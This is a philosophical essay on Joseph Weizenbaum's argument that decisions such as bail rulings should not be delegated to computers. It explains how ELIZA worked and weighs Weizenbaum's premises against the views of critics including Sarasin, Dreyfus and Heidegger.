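# Human judgment and machine calculation: the argument that some decisions should not be delegated to computers

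## Judgment, calculation and the ELIZA program

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote one of the first programs that could hold something like a conversation. He spent much of his later career arguing that people should not delegate certain decisions to computers, even ones that computers are able to make. He and the critics who followed him hold that people act in a world that means something to them, whereas computers only calculate.

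Suppose a judge must decide whether a defendant waits for his trial at home or in jail. He missed a court date two years ago, and when the judge asks why, she learns that he was sitting with his dying mother. She considers the charge, what a few months in jail would do to his job, and what the alleged victim has to fear, and she releases him. A program given his age, his record and the missed date multiplies each by a number, adds up the results, finds the total below a threshold and also prints "release."

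If a judge and a program would both release a defendant, there are three possible answers to whether it matters which of them decides, and each needs its own argument. Perhaps nothing important differs, in which case it makes sense to compare the judge and the program over thousands of defendants and use whichever makes fewer mistakes. Perhaps the difference is that the judge knew what it is to lose a mother, while the program had a column for missed dates. Or perhaps it is that the defendant can ask the judge why, and she has to answer for her decision.

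Calculation means producing an output by applying formal operations to symbols or numbers, whatever these stand for. A program that adds a column of numbers gets the same total whether they are prices or rainfall figures. Judgment means reaching a view on a particular case by weighing what matters in it, where no rule settles the weights. A judge does this when deciding how much a defendant's dying mother counts against a missed court date, if no statute settles the question. People also calculate, as a clerk does when reading a fine off a table. The definition of judgment doesn't rule out a machine that judges, and whether one could exist is part of the dispute.

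The difference claim is that machine outputs differ in kind from human meaning-making, even when the words or the verdict are the same. The delegation claim is that people should not delegate certain decisions to machines, even if machines can make them. Someone can hold either claim without the other. A court administrator could agree that a bail program understands nothing and install it anyway, because with it the court jails fewer people who would have turned up for trial. Someone else could believe that a machine will one day judge exactly as the judge does, and still think that a court owes a defendant facing jail a decision by another human being. So proving that machines differ in kind from people would not by itself show that courts should do without them. The argument would also need a premise about why that difference matters for bail.

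Weizenbaum defended both claims in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces Weizenbaum's contrast between judging and calculating to the political theorist Hannah Arendt. The phrases "worlds of meaning" and "worlds of calculation" summarize his argument but are not a quotation from him. In the first phrase, "world" means the web of purposes, practices and other people in which things matter to someone.

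### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum came to these questions through a program he described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). A person at a remote typewriter typed a statement in ordinary English and got a typed reply. He named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower girl in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. The program took its conversation from a script, a separate list of keywords and rules that anyone could rewrite, and scripts existed in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking.

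Weizenbaum explained how ELIZA works by describing a foreigner who has a good ear and almost no English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He can reply this way to whatever follows "I am" without knowing what the words mean.

ELIZA produced each reply in four steps. It read the input from left to right and looked up each word in the script's dictionary of keywords, swapping "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" as it went. If it found several keywords, it took the one with the highest rank, a number the script's writer had assigned. It then tried that keyword's decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into pieces, until one fitted. Finally, it applied a reassembly rule, a template that builds the reply from stock words and, in some cases, one or more of the pieces.

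The conversation that Weizenbaum published opens with the user typing "Men are all alike." The script, which he printed as an appendix, shows how the program chose its reply. Two of the four words are keywords. "Are" has no rank and so counts as 0, while "alike" has rank 10, so the program uses "alike". "Alike" shares a list of rules with "same" and, in some sentences, "like". The only decomposition rule on that list is (0), where the zero stands for any number of words, so it matches every sentence. The first reassembly rule is the fixed phrase "In what way", which the program types as its reply.

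Without the entry for "alike", ELIZA would have used "are" as its keyword. The pattern for "are" (0 ARE 0) would have split the sentence into "men", "are" and "all alike", and the reply would have been "Did you think they might not be all alike", which is grammatical but rather odd. The good reply depended on Weizenbaum's guess that someone who calls things alike can usually say how.

The same rules produce the rest of the conversation. Each time a pattern fits, the program moves on to the next template in its list, so when the user later remarks that ELIZA is like her father in some ways, she gets "What resemblance do you see", the second phrase on the list that supplied "In what way". When she types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program drops "Well" because no keyword precedes the comma, swaps the pronouns, finds "my" and returns "Your boyfriend made you come here". It also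 stores a second version of that sentence. Much later she types the single word "Bullies". Because this contains no keyword, the program returns the stored version as a question about whether this is connected with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here", which looks like a therapist making a connection.

Weizenbaum did not claim that the script contained no knowledge. The rule for answering "Everybody hates me" by asking for someone in particular rests on a hypothesis that people who say "everybody" tend to have somebody in mind, but Weizenbaum formed that hypothesis, not the program. He also proposed a stricter test of understanding than keeping up a conversation, which was drawing valid conclusions from what one is told. ELIZA could not pass it because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. If a user said he was unmarried and then mentioned his wife, the program would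 not notice the apparent contradiction.

### How people responded

Some ELIZA users were, in Weizenbaum's words, "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He later wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with it, and that short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His best-known example is his secretary. According to the L.A. Times column *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, she had watched him work on the program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

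These are anecdotes, mostly from Weizenbaum himself, and they don't establish how common the reaction was or how long it lasted. Still, the pattern became familiar enough to be named the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies read as if it had some. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Berry quotes, described it in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strung together.

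The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought that its users were doing something perfectly ordinary rather than suffering from a delusion. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs his largely unpublished research from his archive. On Garfinkel's account, people who talk to each other assume that the other party is competent and is following the same rules, and they work to make sense of each turn until that assumption breaks down. ELIZA did not meet these expectations, so its users did extra work, which made them feel more invested in the conversation. In earlier experiments, Garfinkel had given people random yes-or-no answers to their questions and found that they were often more satisfied with these. He wrote scripts for ELIZA and a similar program called LYRIC that he could deliberately disrupt to see which human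 habits had kept the conversation going.

Weizenbaum's 1966 explanation is closer to Garfinkel's than his later talk of delusion suggests. He chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, along with any insight and background knowledge he attributes to the other party.

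Both accounts hold that the user supplies the meaning of the exchange, but they disagree about whether the user has made a mistake. This has a limited but useful consequence for the difference claim. A user's impression that a reply shows understanding is very weak evidence that the program understood, but it doesn't follow that no program ever could.

### What Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, machines. This differs from the usual account, in which ELIZA was the first chatbot and its success frightened its inventor. The full title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and the paper sketches experiments. In one, subjects would believe that a person was typing in another room while the experimenter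 gradually made the program worse, to find when they stopped believing this. In another, the experimenter would tell subjects that they were talking to a machine and see what they came to think of it. An unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, which he signed, starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

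Weizenbaum was interested in the subject before he wrote ELIZA. In 1962 he published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article about a simple strategy for a five-in-a-row board game. Much of the article discusses how observers stop calling a program intelligent once they see how it works.

Ciston, Berry and colleagues argue the case in a book, *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), based on the original source code, which researchers had recovered from the MIT archives, and on scripts that had been missing for decades. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) summarise the book's thesis that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and never just the pattern-matching therapist people remember. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got the recovered code running again on an emulated IBM 7094, the model of computer Weizenbaum had used.

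The case for the platform reading is good but not conclusive. Shrager himself calls it a hypothesis. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments he sketched, and he later gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler explanation, that ELIZA was meant to simulate or caricature a therapist. The works that favour the platform reading also share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

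Weizenbaum had already warned in 1966 that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that the person responsible for such a decision, like ELIZA's user, must decide how far to believe the machine. ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and so "perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". In the bail case, this warning applies to a judge who reads the program's printout before she rules. At this stage his concern was misplaced trust, so the warning would no longer apply if the trust proved to be deserved. He also did not yet draw a sharp line between people and machines. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines.

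### How a language model differs from ELIZA

Unlike ELIZA, a current language model has no script. It is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. The developers start with random values, feed the network text from a huge collection, and have it assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the parameters hold a great deal of information about how words go together. To produce text, the model calculates probabilities for the next token from the conversation so far, picks a token based on them, adds it to the end and repeats. It can reply to "Men are all alike" without a script entry for "alike",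 and anything earlier in the conversation can affect the reply.

Developers usually train the model further, adjusting the same parameters using example answers written by people, ratings of which answer is better, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that runs. This training turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and completes tasks. Shrager judged in 2024 that language models were more like ELIZA than like earlier programs built around explicit representations of meaning, and that they coped about as badly as ELIZA when a conversation changed direction or referred back to something earlier. The second claim is out of date. The complaint that ELIZA matched a few dozen handwritten patterns and forgot nearly everything therefore does not apply to language models. A language model does still calculate, in the sense defined above, because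 its arithmetic runs the same way whatever the numbers stand for. ELIZA's simplicity does not settle whether that kind of calculation can amount to meaning something.

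## Weizenbaum's argument that some decisions should not be given to computers

Weizenbaum's 1976 argument against delegation would still apply if computers became far more capable than ELIZA, which he thought was possible. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, reviewed *Computer Power and Human Reason* and took its first main point to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied on 16 April 1976, in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), that he had never set such a limit. He quoted page 210 of his book: "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain.

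Weizenbaum did accept McCarthy's second point, that there are tasks people should not program computers to do. Bruce Buchanan (1976), another computer scientist at Stanford, described the whole book in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* as being about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum therefore had to explain why a machine that might be cleverer than any judge should not decide whether a defendant goes free.

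### The premises

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg called the book "a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in a review he sent to the *New York Times*, as Lederberg (1976) told McCarthy. A reader has to assemble the argument from several passages. In order, it runs:

1. What a being understands depends on the experience that formed it.
2. The experience that forms a computer must differ from the experience that forms a human being.
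3. So a computer's intelligence, however great, is alien to some range of human affairs.
4. A decision within that range must rest on grounds that a person could accept.
5. An intelligence that is alien to a matter decides it on other grounds, even when its decision is "correct".
6. So people ought not to give computers the decisions in that range.

The first three steps follow Weizenbaum's letter closely. He used "socialization" to mean the process that forms a computer or a person as it acquires knowledge from its experience of the world. An alien intelligence can still be a capable one. For example, an able and fair-minded American judge might have to decide in a Japanese family court who should care for an elderly widow. She could learn the statute, and an interpreter could translate all the testimony. But without a Japanese upbringing, she might still miss what everyone else in the room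 understood when the eldest son hesitated before offering to care for the widow.

Weizenbaum says little about why a computer's upbringing must differ from a person's. He raises the question on page 210 but says the answer is so obvious that asking seems "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene", and *Human-like Computers* remarks that he didn't bother to give it. *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book by Angus (1979), answers for him that the concerns people bring to a decision are rooted in the human body and in history. Weizenbaum's later remarks are consistent with this answer. In a conversation that Pörksen published as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he said that experience shapes people and that their history begins before they are born. He told a panel at Davos in 2008 that an artificial companion "was never a child" and "has no history", according to The New Republic's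 *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*

He was also inconsistent about how much of human life the argument covers. In the letter, he refers to "a certain range of human affairs". But in a passage from page 223 that Today in Science History reproduces, he describes a computer's intelligence as alien to "genuine human problems and concerns" without restriction. The narrower version is easier to defend because it lets computers handle payroll and weather forecasts, but it needs a boundary between such tasks and those computers should not do, and Weizenbaum mostly gives examples instead. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture summary, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, and Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* adds teaching.

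The fourth and fifth steps come from page 227, where Weizenbaum grants that computers may sometimes arrive at "correct" decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". These steps connect the difference claim to the delegation claim because they imply that a court owes the defendant a decision on grounds he could accept. Weizenbaum saw that he needed a moral premise here, and wrote on the same page that the limits on using computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts".

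### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and can also flip coins, but he distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes deciding as a computational activity that someone can eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, the bail program decides when its total falls below the threshold, while the judge chooses when she concludes that a man who missed court to sit with his dying mother is not someone who evades court.

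The contrast between judgment and calculation is hard to define. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage from page 44 in which Weizenbaum rejects the word "judgment" for a computer's decision because the computer would reach it by logic alone and could reach only one outcome. But having only one possible outcome can't be what separates calculation from judgment. A language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently, and nobody would say that adding randomness to a calculation turns it into a choice. The appeal to emotions does not settle much either, since a program can take as input a number for how upset a witness seemed.

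Angus complained that a reader finishes the book still wondering what judgment is. His own discussion suggests that judgment is deciding which things to count as the same kind, which is a better answer than either of Weizenbaum's. Schoolteachers tell children that they can't add apples and oranges, but they can if they count both as pieces of fruit. Arithmetic works either way, so it can't determine which way to count. In the bail case, someone has to decide whether a court date missed because the defendant was at a deathbed counts as the same thing as one missed because he was in a bar. A judge decides this when she hears the explanation, while a program that adds up missed dates has the answer built in.

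This makes the idea of choosing more specific, because it now includes determining which descriptions of a case matter. But it also makes the distinction between people and machines harder to defend. With a simple scoring program, a person picked the headings in advance. A language model can read the defendant's explanation and propose a heading that nobody gave it. Whether that counts as judgment depends on what one thinks is happening inside the model, which can't be settled by the contrast between deciding and choosing.

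### What Weizenbaum took from Arendt, Horkheimer and Mumford

Weizenbaum thought that both people and machines can calculate. On page 14 he quoted a remark of Arendt's about the officials who made and carried out American policy in the Vietnam years. As *The Limits of Computation* reproduces it, these officials prided themselves on being rational, and they "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt called their confidence in the calculability of reality "utterly irrational". These officials had all had human childhoods, so a human upbringing does not guarantee judgment, though it may be necessary for it.

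Weizenbaum called what had gone wrong "instrumental reason", which is reasoning about the best means to an end without examining the end itself. He took the idea from Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher and leading member of the Frankfurt School of social theorists. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer argued that reason had once included asking which ends were worth pursuing, and that modern people had reduced it to fitting means to ends they took for granted.

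Another lecture summary, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, gives an example from the book. Some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral objections were not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Their reasoning about means may have been quite good, but it did not require them to ask whether the military aim justified either weapon.

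Weizenbaum took the phrase "Myth of the Machine" from Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. He used it in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) to argue that people had let technology formulate their questions. When large data banks threaten people, a simple man might ask whether anyone needs them, but the technical question is what "electronic wizardry" will make them safe. In his view, people ask whether something will work instead of whether it is good. He was still making this argument at Davos 36 years later. The New Republic reports that he asked "Do we need this?" and the moderator cut him off.

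The worry about the bail program is that someone will give it a number to reduce, such as missed court dates. The program may become excellent at reducing that number, but it will not address whether a court should jail people for what they might do. In a 1985 interview quoted by Today in Science History, Weizenbaum said he feared that if people turned social and political problems over to computers, the most important questions would never be asked.

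I think this justifies watching whoever sets the goal, but not singling out the computer. The court's administrators can ask whether the goal is right before they install the program, and Arendt's officials failed to ask even though no machine was involved. Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist, objected in 1980 that the dangers lay in global power structures, not in technology. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("aged badly"), cites Lem's review as the harshest the book received. Angus made a friendlier version of the same complaint, that Weizenbaum describes what instrumental reason does but never explains why people prefer it. Weizenbaum adopted the diagnosis made by Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno but left out their explanation, which was that a society built on exchange makes unlike things comparable by turning them into quantities.

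Sarasin, a historian at Zurich, also objects to this part of the book. Weizenbaum treats the clock as the first autonomous machine, meaning one that runs on an internal model of some part of the world, and he says that clock time gave people a poorer reality because it pushed aside direct experience. Sarasin calls this conservative cultural criticism and thinks that someone could have written it in the nineteenth century, and he has a point about the history. He also notes that Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as if there were only one kind, when the computer scientist Alan Kay was already designing a notebook-sized machine for children to play and draw with. But the numbered argument doesn't depend on clocks having made experience worse, or on there being only one kind of computer. Experience shapes what someone understands in either case, and the use of some computers for drawing doesn't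 settle whether a bail decision should be delegated to one.

### Programs that nobody understands

In 1972 Weizenbaum made another argument against handing decisions to computers, one that does not use the idea of alien intelligence. He contrasted programs that rest on an explicit theory with programs that people have patched together until they work. His examples of the first kind were Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, and Dendral, a chemistry program that Buchanan had helped to write. If a user thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer and there is no programming error, he must disagree with some piece of mathematics, which he can look up. Weizenbaum did not object to such programs, even though Mathlab could do more applied mathematics than many mathematicians could.

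The patchworks Weizenbaum had in mind included the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. By then, no single person or small group understood how the whole system worked. Weizenbaum concluded that such a system's decisions rest on criteria that nobody knows explicitly. He also thought that nobody could correct the system, because a substantial change to a program one doesn't understand will very likely break it.

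Weizenbaum concluded that nobody is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and that there is "finally no basis on which one can challenge" it. He compared this with his father, who ended arguments by saying "it is written". The young Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, work out that person's values and disagree. An officer who doubts a target list from a patchwork program can do none of this, because the list has no author whose values the officer could work out.

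Even if nobody understands a program, people can still challenge it by checking its results. The St Andrews lecture uses Deep Blue, the program that played chess against Garry Kasparov, to show that someone can know how a program works without knowing why it made a particular move. But a chess player doesn't need the reason, because the rest of the game will show whether the move was any good. Similarly, a court can test a program's advice by releasing defendants on that advice and counting how many return to court.

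But this reply has gaps in the cases that worried Weizenbaum. If the program sends a man to jail, he cannot show that he would have turned up. If it picks a village as a target, evidence of a mistake comes only after the bombing. Weizenbaum quoted a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people may understand a machine's workings only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to matter. And even if the program has a good record over thousands of defendants, a defendant cannot learn from that record whether the program took his mother into account.

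Sarasin finds the argument from incomprehensibility unconvincing for a different reason. People use many tools whose workings they don't understand, and he doesn't see why this means surrendering their reason. He is right about users, since a driver who knows nothing about gearboxes hasn't surrendered his reason. But somebody understands the gearbox, and Weizenbaum's complaint was that nobody understood the target selection system. A gearbox also doesn't produce conclusions that people have to accept or dispute. So I would keep the argument but weaken its conclusion. When nobody understands a program, people can't challenge the reasons for its results, although they can still challenge the results themselves, sometimes too late.

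In this weaker form, the argument applies to a different set of programs from the argument about alien intelligence. It includes programs that have nothing to do with grief or justice, such as the operating systems that Weizenbaum said nobody liked and nobody could get rid of. It does not apply to programs that people understand. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that even very large systems can be comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". Language models are about as far from this as a program can get. Their developers write the training procedure, but no person writes the parameters, and the models contain no theory of bail that a defendant could look up.

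### "Now" and "always"

On page 227 of the book, Weizenbaum gives two answers to the question of how long the ban should last. He first claims that computers decide "always and necessarily" on unacceptable grounds, in which case no progress in computing could lift the ban. A few lines later, he points out that nobody yet knows how to build a wise computer and concludes that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", which implies that the ban lasts until somebody builds one.

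Weizenbaum's claim that computers should not now be given tasks that demand wisdom requires only the premises that computers were not wise in 1976 and that such tasks should go to someone who is. This is hardly more than common sense, and it would equally rule out an unwise person as a judge. His claim that some decisions should never be given to computers requires different premises. One is that the way a computer is formed must differ from the way a person is, however good the engineering gets, and the other is that this difference undermines the grounds of the computer's decisions.

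A permanent ban includes a ban now, so strictly speaking there is no contradiction. Weizenbaum calls the "now" sentence the "most elementary insight" to emerge, and he probably meant it as the least that any reader should accept. But many readers will accept only that, which leaves them no reason to keep the ban if a later machine seems wise. Someone also has to say what would count as wisdom in a machine.

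Sarasin notices a similar wavering. On his reading, Weizenbaum holds that artificial intelligence will never reach the human level, partly for technical reasons and partly because people can't want it to, and the second reason suggests that it might be technically possible. The claim about technical reasons doesn't fit the book well. In his letter, Weizenbaum cites page 198 of the book, which warns against arguing from present ignorance that computers can't do something. If he meant that warning, "always" has to rest entirely on how people and machines come to be what they are, not on a prediction that engineers will fail.

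Weizenbaum seems to have preferred the version of the argument in which the ban is permanent. He told Pörksen that arguing with enthusiasts about what is technically feasible was "a losing game", and that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can or can't do. This is sensible advice for someone who thinks the ban is permanent, but anyone who objects only that computers are not yet wise has to keep checking whether that is still true.

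### Whether a different history means alien grounds

The argument for a permanent ban infers that because computers are formed differently from people, the grounds for their decisions are alien to ours. For many subjects this inference fails. One child learns that seven is prime by sharing out sweets and another learns it from a book, but both know the same thing. Weizenbaum concedes this when he limits his claim to a certain range of human affairs. He needs a reason to think that, within this range, the grounds for a decision depend on having lived in a certain way.

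Courts let human judges rule on experiences they have not had, which is a difficulty for Weizenbaum's argument. A judge whose parents are both alive may have to decide a case about a deathbed, and a male judge may have to rule on the dismissal of a pregnant woman. They learn about such experiences from other people, books and years of hearing cases. A language model also learns from what people have written, including many accounts of losing a mother, so its formation is less remote from human life than that of a 1976 program. The judge does start with much more, since she has a body and a family and has been afraid of losing someone, and it is reasonable to think that this matters. But the difference is then at least partly one of degree, and Weizenbaum's "necessarily" holds only if there is a point beyond which no amount of second-hand learning is enough.

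Having a ground for a decision is also different from understanding why that ground counts. Suppose a legislature orders a bail program to disregard any court date that a defendant missed because a parent was dying. The program would then release our defendant on a ground that anyone could accept, even though it has no understanding of grief.

I think the best defence of Weizenbaum here is the next case. A second defendant missed his court date to sit with a dying neighbour, who had raised him after his parents left. The program finds no parent and counts the missed date against him. The judge sees at once that it's the same excuse, because she knows why the first one was good. Someone who doesn't know why a reason counts will tend to misapply it when the facts are unusual, as they often are in human life.

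This shows that a different history can produce different grounds, and gives a reason to expect that it will, but does not show that it must. One can test whether a given program treats the neighbour like the mother, and a language model that has read thousands of family stories might well pass. So the most persuasive form of the argument supports a ban that depends on results, which is the "now" version again. To justify the "always" version, Weizenbaum would have to hold that even a program that granted every excuse exactly as the judge does would be deciding on alien grounds, because nothing mattered to it. That is a claim about meaning, which the argument about upbringing does not prove.

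### Whether alien grounds spoil a correct decision

Weizenbaum's comparison with flipping coins suggests why someone might object to a program that decides on alien grounds, even when it gets the right answer. If a judge released our defendant because a coin came up heads, the result would be right only by luck, and he could just as easily have been jailed. But a program that gets the answer right in nearly every case isn't right just by luck, so the comparison can't support the whole argument.

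A better comparison is a judge who releases the defendant because he supports her football team. Suppose that supporters of this team happen always to turn up for trial, so her method is very reliable. She has still wronged the next defendant, who goes to jail for supporting another team, even if he would have fled. He was entitled to have her consider what he had done and what he had to say. In decisions like this one, the grounds are part of what the court owes the defendant. Nobody is owed particular grounds for a weather forecast, so nobody minds if a program predicts rain from patterns that no meteorologist would think of.

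So the premise about acceptable grounds is plausible for some decisions, roughly those in which someone has to justify his treatment of another person to that person. But applied strictly, it would make many human decisions unacceptable too, because judges do not always decide on the grounds they give. The law article *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* observes that they are "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results". If the judge in our case released the defendant because he reminded her of her brother, and then wrote two pages about his ties to the community, her real ground was no better than the football team.

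Weizenbaum could answer that the judge falls short of a standard that applies to her. The defendant can read her two pages, show that they are incoherent and appeal. I find this convincing, but it changes the argument. The defendant's protection now comes from somebody having to give reasons and stand by them, and the judge's childhood no longer matters. Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint about programs without authors supports that conclusion more directly than his premise about alien intelligence does.

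Weizenbaum wrote that no human being "should be willing" to accept a computer's grounds for a decision, but the defendant may be willing. He might ask for the program if it makes fewer mistakes than the judge and he has reason to think that a judge would send him to jail after one look at him. To argue that he shouldn't want it, Weizenbaum would need to show that a hearing before a person is worth the extra risk of going to jail, and the size of that risk depends on how well judges and programs perform.

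## Meaning as involvement in a shared world

Weizenbaum's permanent ban depends on the claim that nothing matters to a computer, but he said little about what it means for something to matter to anyone. Several philosophers and social scientists said much more, most of them drawing on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts by describing experience as people live it. They hold that things have meaning for a person because she lives in a world, and that a computer can store any number of facts about that world without living in it.

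### Heidegger's hammer

This use of "world" comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who set it out in *Being and Time* (1927). His best-known example is a hammer. A carpenter building a shed picks up the hammer and hits the nail, without first examining its handle and head, estimating its weight and concluding that it would drive nails. While the work goes well, she thinks about the boards and hardly notices the hammer. It is a hammer because of how it relates to nails, boards, the job of fastening them together, and somebody's need to keep the rain off her tools. Without these, the object would still exist and weigh the same, but it would not be a hammer.

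Heidegger called such things equipment, and he called the practical interest that ties them together concern. A world, in this sense, is the arrangement of equipment, purposes and roles in which someone already knows her way around. It includes other people from the start. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), quotes Heidegger's example of the direction signal on a car. The driver operates it, but it is mainly useful to people outside the car, who stop or give way. It works because all of them already share a way of acting in traffic.

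The carpenter could put some of what she knows into sentences, for example that the long nails are in the left-hand drawer. Heidegger thought that most of her knowledge could not be expressed this way, and that the relations making up a world "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization". *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, distinguishes a universe from a world. A universe, such as the physical universe, is a set of related facts that means nothing in itself. The world of physics, by contrast, includes the purposes, skills and practices that make a measurement worth taking.

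If this is right, the judge and the bail program differ in more than the number of facts they have. The judge sees a missed court date as something a person did, in a city where buses run late, people fall ill and many are afraid of courtrooms.

### Why Dreyfus thought that no list of facts would be enough

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s, when researchers there were writing programs that stored facts as explicit statements and applied explicit rules to them. Brey (2001) points out that the phenomenologists had discussed technology only in rather general terms. Dreyfus turned their descriptions of experience into specific claims about what such programs could not do.

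Dreyfus's main argument is that a computer cannot tell which facts are relevant. Facts are relevant only in relation to what people are trying to do. The weight of a chess piece, for example, is irrelevant to someone playing chess but may matter to someone manufacturing chess sets. Any fact might become relevant to some purpose. A computer, he argued, is not in a situation that gives it such purposes, so it has no way to set most facts aside. If it examines them all, it will never finish, and if its programmers exclude some in advance, it will sometimes miss things that an intelligent person with the same information would notice.

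Dreyfus borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a computer bets on horses. Its programmers give it each horse's age, jockey and past results, and Dreyfus conceded that with these alone it might do better than the average human tipster. But one of the jockeys is in no state to ride well because his mother died the day before. The computer may have stored the fact that people often do less than their best after a bereavement, but nobody will have labelled it as a fact about horse racing, because it bears on countless other things too. If the computer instead retrieves everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it will have to work through irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs.

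The programmers could add a rule that a death in the family counts against a jockey, but then the program must determine when to apply it. Smith may have hated his mother, or he may ride better when he has something to forget. A second rule could cover these cases, but it would have its own exceptions. Dreyfus concluded that this regress of rules can stop only if something other than a rule determines what is relevant.

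Adding more facts does not help either. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), Dreyfus discusses the sentence "The box was in the pen", which the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used to show why computers translated so badly. A reader who knows how big toy boxes are will realize that this is a playpen, and Bar-Hillel thought readers rely on a huge stock of such facts. Dreyfus replied that if somebody whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, it may well be about a writing pen, because the situation determines how much the same facts about size count.

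Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they are already in a situation. The bettor wants to pick a winner, and he understands a race as a dangerous effort that can go wrong in many ways. When he reads in the obituaries that Smith's mother has died, it strikes him at once, whereas the news that Smith's second cousin has become a dogcatcher does not. Taylor insisted that the bettor's concern shapes how he takes in the facts, rather than filtering them afterward. Someone who is surrounded by thugs and fears for his life sees a bulge in a pocket as a threat. Seeing it that way is part of being afraid, and he doesn't first register the bulge and then look up what it implies.

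Dreyfus's account supplies an explanation that Weizenbaum's remarks about alien intelligence lacked. On this account, the judge can see that sitting with a dying neighbor is the same excuse as sitting with a dying mother because she is familiar with such situations, while a program to which nothing matters would need another rule to cover the neighbor.

A programmer might reply by giving the computer concerns in the form of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the program should prefer it. Dreyfus answered that a program has to check its progress against a table of objectives at set intervals, while a person's interest in the outcome constantly shapes what she notices. He also thought that people often discover what they need only when they get it. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, so no earlier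 list of his needs would have included her.

### Skill and the body

Dreyfus held that bodily skill lets people do much of what they could not do by following rules. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly, but at some point she stops following them and drives much better. Dreyfus saw no evidence that she still follows them unconsciously and very fast. In his view, an observer can describe a skilled performance using rules that play no part in producing it.

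He relied here on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who gave the body a central place in perception. Someone who waves her hand at random, touches something and finds that satisfying can do it again. She has then learned to bring her hand to an object without calculating where either is. Similarly, a blind man using a cane attends to what the cane touches, not to the pressure in his palm.

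The body also has expectations. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first, and wants to spit it out. Once he realizes it's milk, he can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus took this to show that people grasp a whole first, and that the whole then determines how they interpret the details. He thought that a computer, by contrast, had to build the whole from details it had already identified.

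In 1988 the two brothers applied this to common sense. Researchers had spent years trying to write down what everybody knows about how ordinary objects behave, but they kept finding that their facts and rules made sense only to someone who already had common sense. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that there may be no theory to write down. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years learns what they typically do and how to respond, and common sense about them may consist only of what the child learns this way.

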